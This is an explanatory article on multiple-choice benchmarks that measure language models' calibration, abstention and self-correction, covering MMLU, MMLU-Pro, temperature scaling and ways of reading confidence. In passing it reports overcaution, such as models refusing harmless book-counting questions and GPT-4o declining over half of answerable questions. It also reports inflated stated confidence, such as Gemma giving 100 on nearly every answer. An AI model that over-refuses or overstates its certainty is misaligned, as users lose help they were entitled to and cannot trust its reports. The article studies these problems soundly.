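# Multiple-choice benchmarks for testing calibration and refusal in language models

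## What these tests measure and why they use multiple choice

Multiple-choice benchmarks are fixed sets of exam-style questions, each with a short list of possible answers. Researchers use them to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People usually quote the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Researchers also use the questions to test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, whether it declines to answer when it lacks the necessary knowledge, and whether it corrects a mistake when given a second try.

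*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes this question among the worked examples shown to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the answer is 76. Test writers call the wrong options *distractors*, and 75 is a good one because people get it if they subtract 25 from 100 and forget that the list includes both ends.

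### How sure is the model?

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the answer 75, 15% to 76 and 5% to the other two options combined. It picks 75, which is wrong. Its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, is 80%. One wrong answer doesn't make 80% a bad number to report, because a model that gets exactly four out of five such answers right still gets one wrong.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It can only be measured over a group of answers, not a single one. For example, a tester takes all the questions on which the model's confidence was near 80% and counts the right answers. If about 80% are right, the model is calibrated at that level; if 55% are right, it is overconfident there. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over all levels.

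*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. It is easy to confuse with calibration, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, describes a model that gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% confidence on every one. It has almost no calibration error, but its confidence can't help anyone tell which answers to believe. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone for the same reason. Conversely, a model could get half its questions right and report 99% confidence on each right answer and 95% on each wrong one. Its confidence would separate the answers perfectly but be 47 points too high on average. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.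 Grimbly's model scores 0.5, which means no discrimination, and the overconfident model scores a perfect 1.

Accuracy is also separate from calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 recent models 200 unpublished four-option questions each and asked for an answer and a probability. It scored them with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% right, and its Brier score of 0.103 was the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. That tie is weak evidence for the paper's main finding, that Claude was the best calibrated and Gemini was not. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question provides better evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, getting only 70.5% right but still achieving a Brier score of 0.105. Five of the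 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence every time.

### Will it decline?

The tester then repeats the counting question with a fifth choice, "I don't know". *Refusal* is any failure to give an answer, and *abstention* is refusal because the model does not know the answer or sees no valid option. Abstaining is better than answering for the model that leans towards 75, but a model that would have picked 76 loses a correct answer by abstaining. The tester can also delete 76 from the list, which makes declining the correct response.

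Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models the same 1,000 factual questions with and without an option to abstain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7% right when it had to choose an answer. After a standard rescaling, its confidence had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90, both good scores. When abstaining was allowed, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

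That is a small gain in accuracy for the number of questions the model declined. If it had declined only the questions it got wrong the first time, it would have declined 36.3% of the total. With an AUROC of 0.90, even just dropping its least confident answers should have raised accuracy on the rest well above 69.1%. So a model can have a good confidence signal without using it well. Models also abstain at very different rates under the same prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the time.

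*Policy refusal* is declining to answer because the content looks disallowed, for example on copyright or safety grounds. Some *ConfidenceBench* questions ask the model to count to a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to answer many of these, mostly because of copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Counting these refusals as abstentions would wrongly credit the models with recognising the limits of their knowledge.

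Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety are hard to tell apart from their wording, and they also overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requests that differed mainly in the reason to refuse. One request might concern a person who does not exist, and the other a real person whose details are private. In six small open models, both kinds of refusal shifted the internal activity in largely the same direction, and differences emerged mainly in the later layers. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer, including refusals over potential harm, so a published "abstention rate" may include either kind or both.

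### Will it change a wrong answer?

Finally, the tester shows the model its answer, 75, and asks it to look again. *Self-correction* is changing a wrong first answer to the right one on a second attempt, so changing 75 to 76 counts but changing 75 to 22 does not. A model that first answered 76 and then switches to 75 has replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after revision shows only the net change, not how many answers it corrected or spoiled. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of 29 models with downloadable weights, counts four outcomes separately: right answers kept, right answers lost, wrong answers kept and wrong answers repaired. It also distinguishes recognizing that an answer is wrong from predicting that a revision will improve it. A model that is excellent at telling its right answers from its wrong ones might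 give a wrong answer suitably low confidence and still not find a better one when it revises.

A model that rarely changes its answers to multiple-choice questions can look better than it is. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five rounds of review and found that they rarely changed their multiple-choice answers, whether right or wrong. When the models had to write out answers to the same questions, they changed them much more often, both correcting mistakes and replacing right answers with wrong ones.

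### What the format offers

A tester could run all of this without options, by asking how many numbers are in the list and letting the model write its own answer, but grading is the first obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is notoriously hard to evaluate and lacks a standard measure, whereas a program can compare one letter with another. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) still used this format. It required ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to return one option letter, a justification of at most 30 words, and a whole number from 1 to 100 for the probability of being right. Software can read the letter and the number directly, over thousands of questions.

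The format also has a known *chance rate*, the share of right answers expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Scores can be compared with this baseline. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on the four-option questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is no evidence of knowledge. The chance rate is also a baseline for confidence, since a model that has no basis for choosing among four options should report 25%.

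Adding distractors lowers the score expected from guessing. For *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to expand the list from four options to ten, and experts then removed any distractor that turned out to be correct. That left 83% of the questions with all ten options and an average of 9.47 options per question, so the real chance rate is at least 10.6%. That rate applies only if the guesser cannot rule out any options. Kumaran and colleagues used a question about who received a certain engineering award in 2010, with "Golden Gate" as one of the four options. Anyone who notices that this is not a person has a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

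For calibration, the most useful feature of multiple choice is the closed list of answers. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the prompt ends with "Answer:", a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one, which gives a full probability distribution over the answers the test allows. In free text, the model's probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "76", "seventy-six" and "there are 76 numbers". For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, considered it crucial that the model see the options before it chooses. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, argue that the classical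 calibration measures suit multiple choice but fail for open-ended questions, where there is no fixed set of answers and commercial systems often do not expose their probabilities.

The full distribution also shows how much probability a model gave each wrong answer. The imaginary model put 15% on 76 and next to nothing on 22 or 23, which looks like a slip at the ends of the list rather than ignorance of counting. Right-or-wrong scoring discards this information. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. Using the models' preferences among wrong answers, they predicted unseen responses more accurately than standard methods that record only right and wrong.

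### MMLU, the standard example

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) benchmark in 2020. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra and virology to professional law and US foreign policy. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for graduate admissions. Some subjects come at several levels, such as elementary, high school and college mathematics. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right. The often-quoted expert level of 89.8% is an estimate based on the 95th percentile of human test-takers where Hendrycks and colleagues had the figures, and on an educated guess where they did not.

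MMLU was used to test calibration from the start. The largest GPT-3 model answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, and in some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, but the answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on MMLU and many similar tests, provided the prompt showed the answer options with letters.

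MMLU is nearly saturated as a test of knowledge. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the best scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). MMLU-Pro is also approaching saturation, with leading models above 87%, according to VentureBeat's *frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, an article on Stanford's AI Index. Calibration researchers still use both question sets and their translations, but high accuracy leaves them few errors to study. A model that is right 92% of the time gives only eight wrong answers per hundred questions for checking whether its confidence drops when it should.

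### What people want calibration for

These tests are meant to help people decide when to trust a model's answer, when to withhold it and when to pass the question to a person or a stronger model. For example, a clinic might let a chatbot answer when its confidence is above 80% and send all other questions to a nurse. This rule needs discrimination, so that wrong answers mostly fall below the 80% threshold, and calibration, so that the clinic knows what error rate to expect above it.

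Grimbly measured the effect of weak discrimination using MMLU questions that professional translators had put into 16 African languages. Token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Seven models could answer, on average, 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding their own English error rates, if they started with the questions they were most confident about. Recalibrating the confidence reduced calibration error but did not change that share, because the answers stayed in the same order of confidence.

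The clinic's rule also works only if 80% means the same thing for a question typed in a patient's own words as it did for exam questions with four printed answers, one of them always right. Benchmark scores come from the exam questions, but people cite them to support claims about the model in general. What can we conclude about a model's calibration from a good score on such a test?

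## Choosing the questions and dividing them into splits

A good calibration score means little if the tester had already used the same questions to adjust the model's confidence, or if the questions were so easy that the model got almost all of them right. To avoid reusing questions, testers divide the dataset into *splits*, each used for a single purpose. Splits don't solve the problem of easy questions, so testers also need to choose harder ones.

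Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU with its questions already divided into three sets. The development set has five questions for each of the 57 subjects, which go into the prompt as worked examples. The validation set has 1,540 questions for choosing settings, and the test set has 14,079 for the final score. A calibration study can use the same division. The tester uses the validation questions to fit any adjustment to the model's confidence, and uses the test questions only to measure calibration, after all other choices are final.

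### Examples, fitting and testing

Worked examples show a model what form its answer should take, and they also change its confidence. With up to five examples instead of none, GPT-3's accuracy on MMLU rose from about 37.7% to 43.9%, and the largest gap between its average confidence and accuracy in any subject fell from 24 percentage points to 14. A calibration score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a fair comparison of two models requires the same examples for both.

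Newer models have far more knowledge than GPT-3, but can still score poorly because of how they format their answers. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the test, gives results on 200 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.0% with no examples and 54.5% with five, although the wording of the prompt also differed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% both ways because it wrote out its reasoning instead of only the letter the scoring program required. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), the same model gets between 80% and 95% on MMLU, depending on the scoring scheme.

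Fitting includes any tuning the tester does based on the model's results. A common example is temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions to find this number for GPT-4o and another 1,000 for their experiments. They chose 4.1, the value that minimized the expected calibration error.

They report the resulting calibration error, 0.046, alongside that value, so it may well have been measured on the fitting questions, which would make it slightly too low. For the fresh questions they report a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate. This shows that errors become rarer as confidence rises, but not that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error on fresh questions is probably still close to 0.046, because fitting a single number to 1,000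 questions leaves little room for overfitting.

An abstention threshold can look much better than it is if it is tested on the same questions used to choose it. Suppose a tester wants a confidence level above which the model makes no mistakes. On 100 questions, the model's most confident wrong answer has a confidence of 91%, so the tester sets the threshold at 92%. The error rate above the threshold is then zero on those 100 questions, however bad the model is. The tester needs new questions to find out whether the threshold works.

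Choosing the prompt that scores best is also a form of fitting. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 percentage points, and at most by almost 11. A tester who tries all 24 on the test questions and reports the best result can raise the score by several points without changing the model.

Kadavath and colleagues took their prompt examples at random from the test set itself, and for MMLU they mixed examples from all subjects. An example could therefore reveal something about the question that follows, for instance if the two are nearly identical. This probably made little difference to their main result, because a few examples can't reveal much about thousands of questions, and on BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, they typically found good calibration with no examples at all. They could easily have avoided the problem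 by using MMLU's 285 development questions, which are meant to serve as prompt examples.

In a less clear case from the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models that they had trained further on human feedback, and these looked badly miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and did not mention using separate questions to choose the temperature. A single temperature that works on three evaluations is unlikely to be a fluke, but the result is a best case, because a temperature chosen in advance might do worse.

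MMLU-Pro's "validation" subset supplies the worked examples, five for each of 14 disciplines, so a tester who wants to fit a temperature or a threshold has to set aside some of the 12,032 questions in the main set. It's worth checking for duplicates first, because a question with one copy in the fitting set and another in the test set would be used for both fitting and testing. Inspect Evals removed duplicated records from its copy of MMLU only in January 2026.

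### Large and small subjects

Published question counts for MMLU differ slightly. Its three parts add up to 15,904 questions, four fewer than the 15,908 that Hendrycks and colleagues state. The release called cais/mmlu has 14,042 test questions, not 14,079, according to EvalScope's *MMLU*, the documentation of another testing tool. Wang and colleagues counted 13,937 MMLU questions when they began building MMLU-Pro. These differences hardly change an overall score, but they make it harder to compare two studies question by question, so a study should name the release it used.

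In the 14,042-question release, ten subjects have exactly 100 test questions each: abstract algebra, business ethics, college chemistry, college computer science, college mathematics, computer security, global facts, high school computer science, medical genetics and US foreign policy. The five largest are:

| Subject | Test questions |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 |
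| Miscellaneous | 783 |
| Professional psychology | 612 |
| High school psychology | 545 |

Professional law alone has more questions than the ten smallest subjects put together, and the five largest subjects make up 31% of the test.

These sizes mostly follow the supply of free practice questions, so law counts fifteen times as much as medical genetics without anyone having decided that it should. The standard US bar exam has thousands of published practice questions, and there is no equivalent for global facts. Moral scenarios includes questions from a dataset of ethical judgements that Hendrycks and others had already built. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out is longer than most exams for people.

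The mix of subjects can change the result of a calibration study. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found their confidence more reliable in reasoning subjects, such as mathematics, than in knowledge-heavy ones, such as law and history. Models should therefore appear less well calibrated on a test with many law questions. MMLU-Pro spreads its questions more evenly across disciplines than MMLU does, ranging from 381 in history to 1,351 in mathematics.

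### Enough wrong answers

If every question is easy for a model, its confidence bunches near 100% and it makes few mistakes, so the test covers only the top of the confidence scale. A model that can only guess among four options should report 25% every time, so a test made up of very hard questions covers only the bottom. A range of difficulty produces answers at many levels of confidence, with enough right and wrong answers to check each level.

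Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave nine models 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. GPT-5 averaged 98.3% accuracy over three runs, or about 19 wrong answers per run. If the answer key were wrong on 1% of the questions, those errors could account for about 11 of the 19.

We can learn little about GPT-5's uncertainty from 19 errors. If the model is calibrated, answers at 60% confidence are wrong 40% of the time. Even if all 19 errors came from answers at 60%, there could be only about 47 such answers, or 4% of the test, and GPT-5 would have to be completely certain of everything else. In practice the errors would be spread over many confidence levels, with only a few at each.

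Difficulty depends on the model. On the same 1,118 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 got about 37 wrong and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano got about 245 wrong. Weak models are easier to test for calibration because they give more wrong answers, and a question set becomes less useful as models improve. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, MMLU scores distinguished leading models for roughly four years. GPT-3 got about 7,900 of the MMLU test questions wrong. A model with 94% accuracy would get about 840 wrong, which is still a usable number overall but averages only six in a subject with 100 questions.

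Removing easy questions from a benchmark can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four of them got right, which removed 5,886 questions, or 42%. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The questions that other models find easy will mostly be among the 80. If the filter drops 40 of those and only 2 of the wrong ones, the model is right on 40 of the remaining 58, or 69%, even though its answers and its 80% confidence haven't changed.

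The effect is largest for the models that did the filtering and should be smaller for a much stronger model. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from 2025, contains only questions that every model its makers tested had failed to solve, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). Almost any confidence those models expressed on it would therefore look too high.

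It is safer to judge a question's difficulty without looking at whether models answered it correctly. MMLU's levels, from elementary to professional, are one rough guide, but GPT-3 did better on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). For factual questions, the obscurity of the subject is another guide. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of models, samples subjects from the database Wikidata partly by how many Wikimedia sites have a page on them.

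### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. It can make both accuracy and calibration look better. Suppose a model is 90% confident on unfamiliar questions but gets only 70% right, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it has memorised half the test and answers that half correctly with near-total confidence, the gap there is close to zero. The gap over the whole test then falls to about 10 points, even though the model is no better at judging its answers to new questions.

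In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the questions. A model that has memorised a text assigns a high probability to the words in it, so they compared the probability GPT-3 assigned to the questions in each subject with its accuracy in that subject. GPT-3 was not more accurate in subjects with more predictable questions, and the correlation was −0.43 without worked examples and −0.56 with them. They also noted that most of the questions came from PDFs or websites with the answers on a separate page.

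This was reasonable evidence about GPT-3, although averages over whole subjects could hide a few memorised questions in each. It is weak evidence about current models, because MMLU and its answers have been public since 2020. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that well-known benchmarks inevitably end up in training data, which is plausible but doesn't show how much any model has memorised. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so accusations of training on test questions are hard to settle. In 2025, critics suggested that Meta may have done this with its Llama 4 model, which Meta disputed (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

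Switching to MMLU-Pro only partly addresses memorisation. Wang and colleagues took 57% of its questions from MMLU, including all its law, health, history and philosophy questions, and another 34% from a public website of science and engineering problems. The extra distractors make a memorised answer letter less useful, but a model that has memorised the wording of the answer still has an advantage.

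New questions are a better defence. The benchmark LiveBench adds problems every month from recent competitions and other sources. The method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* can produce a new set of factual questions in a few hours by drawing on different people, places and papers. It is a problem if a model has read a question together with its answer options. The model may well have read the facts themselves, but that is acceptable because such questions test knowledge of facts.

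### Comparing the sources

ARC-Challenge is a 2018 set of school science questions. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, which Kumaran and colleagues turned into four-option questions by having a small model write the distractors. The private set is ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions. For each source, the table gives a high score and the number of wrong answers at that score.

| Source | Test questions | Options | High score | Wrong answers left | Exposure |
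|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | above 90% (several models) | under 1,400 | public since 2020 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | above 87% (leading models) | under 1,600 | public since 2024, over half from MMLU |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | mostly 4 | 98.1% (o3) | about 22 | public since 2018 |
| SimpleQA, converted | 1,000 used for testing | 4 | 63.7% (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) | 363 | questions public, distractors new |
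| ConfidenceBench | 200 | 4 | 82.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | about 35 | unpublished |

ARC-Challenge is the weakest choice for a current model. On the score-tracking site CodeSOTA, Wikiel (2026) found that the scores of three 2025 models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were within 0.8 percentage points of each other. MMLU-Pro yields the most wrong answers, and Tao and colleagues chose it because it was harder and less saturated than older benchmarks.

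GPT-4o made many errors on the converted SimpleQA questions, but newer models will make fewer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* lists the original SimpleQA among the benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, and picking from four options is easier than answering unaided. Each question also includes one deliberately unrelated option, such as "Golden Gate" in the question about an engineering award, which makes guessing easier.

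A private set can include questions that no model could have learned to answer. ConfidenceBench's web page *Confidence Bench*, about a 100-question set of the same name, gives the example of a question about the colour in a painting that hung in a particular Madrid flat on 4 January 2025. The right confidence is 25%, however good the model. But such questions check only one level of confidence, and a private set of this size yields few errors of any other kind. Outsiders also can't check the questions or the answer key.

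A tester can get some of the benefits of both public and private questions by measuring calibration on a large public set and repeating the test on a small private one. If the model is much more overconfident on the private questions, the public set may be contaminated, or the private questions may be harder. To distinguish these explanations, the tester needs private questions about as hard as the public ones, but difficulty is hard to match when the model may have memorised some of the public answers.

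## Reading the model's confidence in an answer

Once the questions are chosen and split, the tester needs a confidence figure for every answer. The tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

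### Letter probabilities

Before a language model writes its next token, it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100 ends with "Answer:" and the model produces the scores below. The last row combines all other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, into one. Subtracting 10 from every score keeps the numbers small and doesn't affect the percentages.

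| Next token | Raw score | e^(score − 10) | Share of all tokens | Share of the four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (75) | 10.0 | 1.000 | 72% | 80% |
| B (76) | 8.3 | 0.183 | 13% | 15% |
| C (22) | 6.7 | 0.037 | 3% | 3% |
| D (23) | 6.3 | 0.025 | 2% | 2% |
| Anything else | 8.0 | 0.135 | 10% | |

The last column keeps only the four letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives a confidence of 80% in the answer 75. This step, *renormalisation*, does little harm when the other tokens have only 10% of the probability. If they had 90%, the rescaled figures would describe a response the model was unlikely to give. To guard against this, Müller, Popovič and colleagues tried four prompts on each model in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) and kept the one that put the most probability on the letters. The tester also has to read the right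 token, because "A" with a space in front of it and "A" without one are often different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two ways of handling that space on 15 models.

Reading letter probabilities takes very little compute, since the model has to produce only one token. But the tester needs access to the model's scores or probabilities. Anyone can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but companies often withhold them for their own models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could not get usable probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The typical failure is overconfidence, especially in chat models and after written reasoning.

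### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested the probabilities that four models gave to answer letters. The models had 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One sample question asked for the first president of the United States and offered (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, hard logic questions and TruthfulQA, a somewhat adversarial test of truthfulness. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five worked examples. Larger models were also more accurate, but calibration was not noticeably better on the BIG-bench tasks with higher accuracy.

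Without the lettered list, calibration on BIG-bench was worse, and replacing an option with "none of the above" hurt both calibration and accuracy.

These models had learned only to predict text. The chat models that needed a temperature of 2.5 had also been trained on human feedback. Their poor calibration didn't surprise Kadavath and colleagues, because such training tends to push probability towards the responses that earn the most reward.

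### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides every raw score by the same positive number, the temperature T, before turning the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of option i, its new probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. With T = 2.5, the scores in the table give 50% for A, 25% for B, 13% for C and 11% for D, so confidence falls from 80% to 50%. With T = 0.5 it rises to 97%. A tester who has the probabilities but not the scores can raise each probability to the power 1/T and renormalise, which gives the same result.

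Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model still picks 75, and its accuracy on the whole test stays the same.

The order of *questions* by confidence can change a little, though. For example, if the probabilities are 50%, 17%, 17% and 16% on one question and 48%, 47%, 2.5% and 2.5% on another, the model is more confident on the first. At T = 2.5, its confidence drops to 34% on the first and 38% on the second, so the order reverses. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly, although it can't change accuracy.

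A single temperature also can't fix opposite errors. If a model is overconfident in law and underconfident in mathematics, any temperature that improves its calibration in one subject worsens it in the other.

### Chat models since then

The good calibration results from 2022 are less informative than they seem, because most people use chat models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on MMLU and four other multiple-choice datasets. They measured confidence as the probability of the letter each model wrote, without renormalising it, and found that most of the models were clearly overconfident.

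The same probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. GPT-4 Turbo got 86.6% right with an average AUROC of 0.855, while Falcon 7B got 29.1% right with an AUROC of 0.518, barely above chance. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. There were exceptions, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which was more accurate than Llama 2 70B but had a lower AUROC (0.616 against 0.694).

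Plaut and colleagues found no such link between accuracy and calibration error (the correlation was −0.21) and concluded that calibration would not improve as models became more capable. This is weak evidence because, with 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36. A correlation near the lower end of that range would mean that more accurate models are considerably better calibrated.

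Müller and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models mostly did not. Temperature scaling helps only if the raw scores still differ from question to question. If a model is about 99% confident in every answer, raising the temperature gives every answer a lower but still nearly identical confidence. The AUROCs that Plaut and colleagues measured suggest that confidence scores from the better chat models of 2024 still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

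### A number or phrase from the model

Asking the model for its confidence requires no special access and adds only a few words to the prompt. The prompt might ask for a number from 0 to 100. In their abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues instead offered models ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled them if they did not add up to 1. If a model gives 80% for one option, 45% for another and 0% for the rest, its rescaled confidence in the first option is 64%.

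The typical failure is to repeat a few high, round numbers. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In one of their tests, the model guesses a person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. Chat models gave a multiple of five in 91% of their answers on this test, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models' stated confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true probabilities, at 0.94 on average against 0.48 for chat models.

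*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an extreme case. With its reasoning mode off, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions and got fewer than half of them right. No later adjustment can make these confidence scores useful, because they are almost all the same.

Training models to state better confidence numbers is difficult. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. They then trained one of the models with a reward for calibration. Its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise, because it had mostly switched from one set of frequently used numbers to another. This kind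 of training can only reward or penalise numbers that the model produces, so a model that rarely outputs 30% gets little feedback on when 30% would be right. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly over the range of confidence.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Suppose the tester asks the counting question ten times, letting the model pick its words at random according to their probabilities, and the model answers 75 eight times and 76 twice. The *sampling agreement* for 75 is 80%. The tester needs only the model's answers to calculate this, but has to generate ten of them.

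If the model answers with a letter straight away, sampling its answer repeatedly is a poor substitute for reading the letter's probability. If that probability is 80%, the letter's share of ten samples will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, because its reasoning and final answer can differ between attempts.

Measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agree typically fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. If it always treats the list as though it did not include both ends, all ten samples give the wrong answer, 75, and the measured confidence is 100%. The result also depends on how much randomness the tester allows, since with none the samples should always agree.

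Tao and colleagues compared sampling ten extra responses per MMLU-Pro question with methods that need less compute, using the Qwen3 models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement among the responses had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.149 and 0.705 for the best of the lower-compute methods. Sampling did much worse on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with an ECE of 0.334.

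In a study with 685,000 responses, Müller and colleagues also found that agreement was the only well-calibrated method of the four they tried on long answers. Their version took a lot of computation because models judged each of the four options separately, ten times each, so one question took 40 responses. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per response, or about 168,000 tokens to get the confidence for one question. Because the models judged one option at a time, the result may not carry over fully to picking one of four.

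### Comparing methods on MMLU-Pro

The broadest comparison is by Tao and colleagues, who tested 80 models with a single prompt. It asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. From each response they took three figures:

- the stated number;
- the average probability of the tokens in the whole response (technically a geometric mean);
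- a score for the hedging in the text, from words such as "probably" and "might", which a separate model (Llama 4 Maverick) assigned after they had removed the stated number.

Hedging came out best, with average ECE and AUROC both roughly 10% better than the next-best method. But the averages cover models of very different quality, and the advantage is mostly in the weak ones:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, hedging | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedging |
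|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14.8% | 0.767 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.683 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.1% | 0.498 | 0.397 | 0.525 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 beta | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

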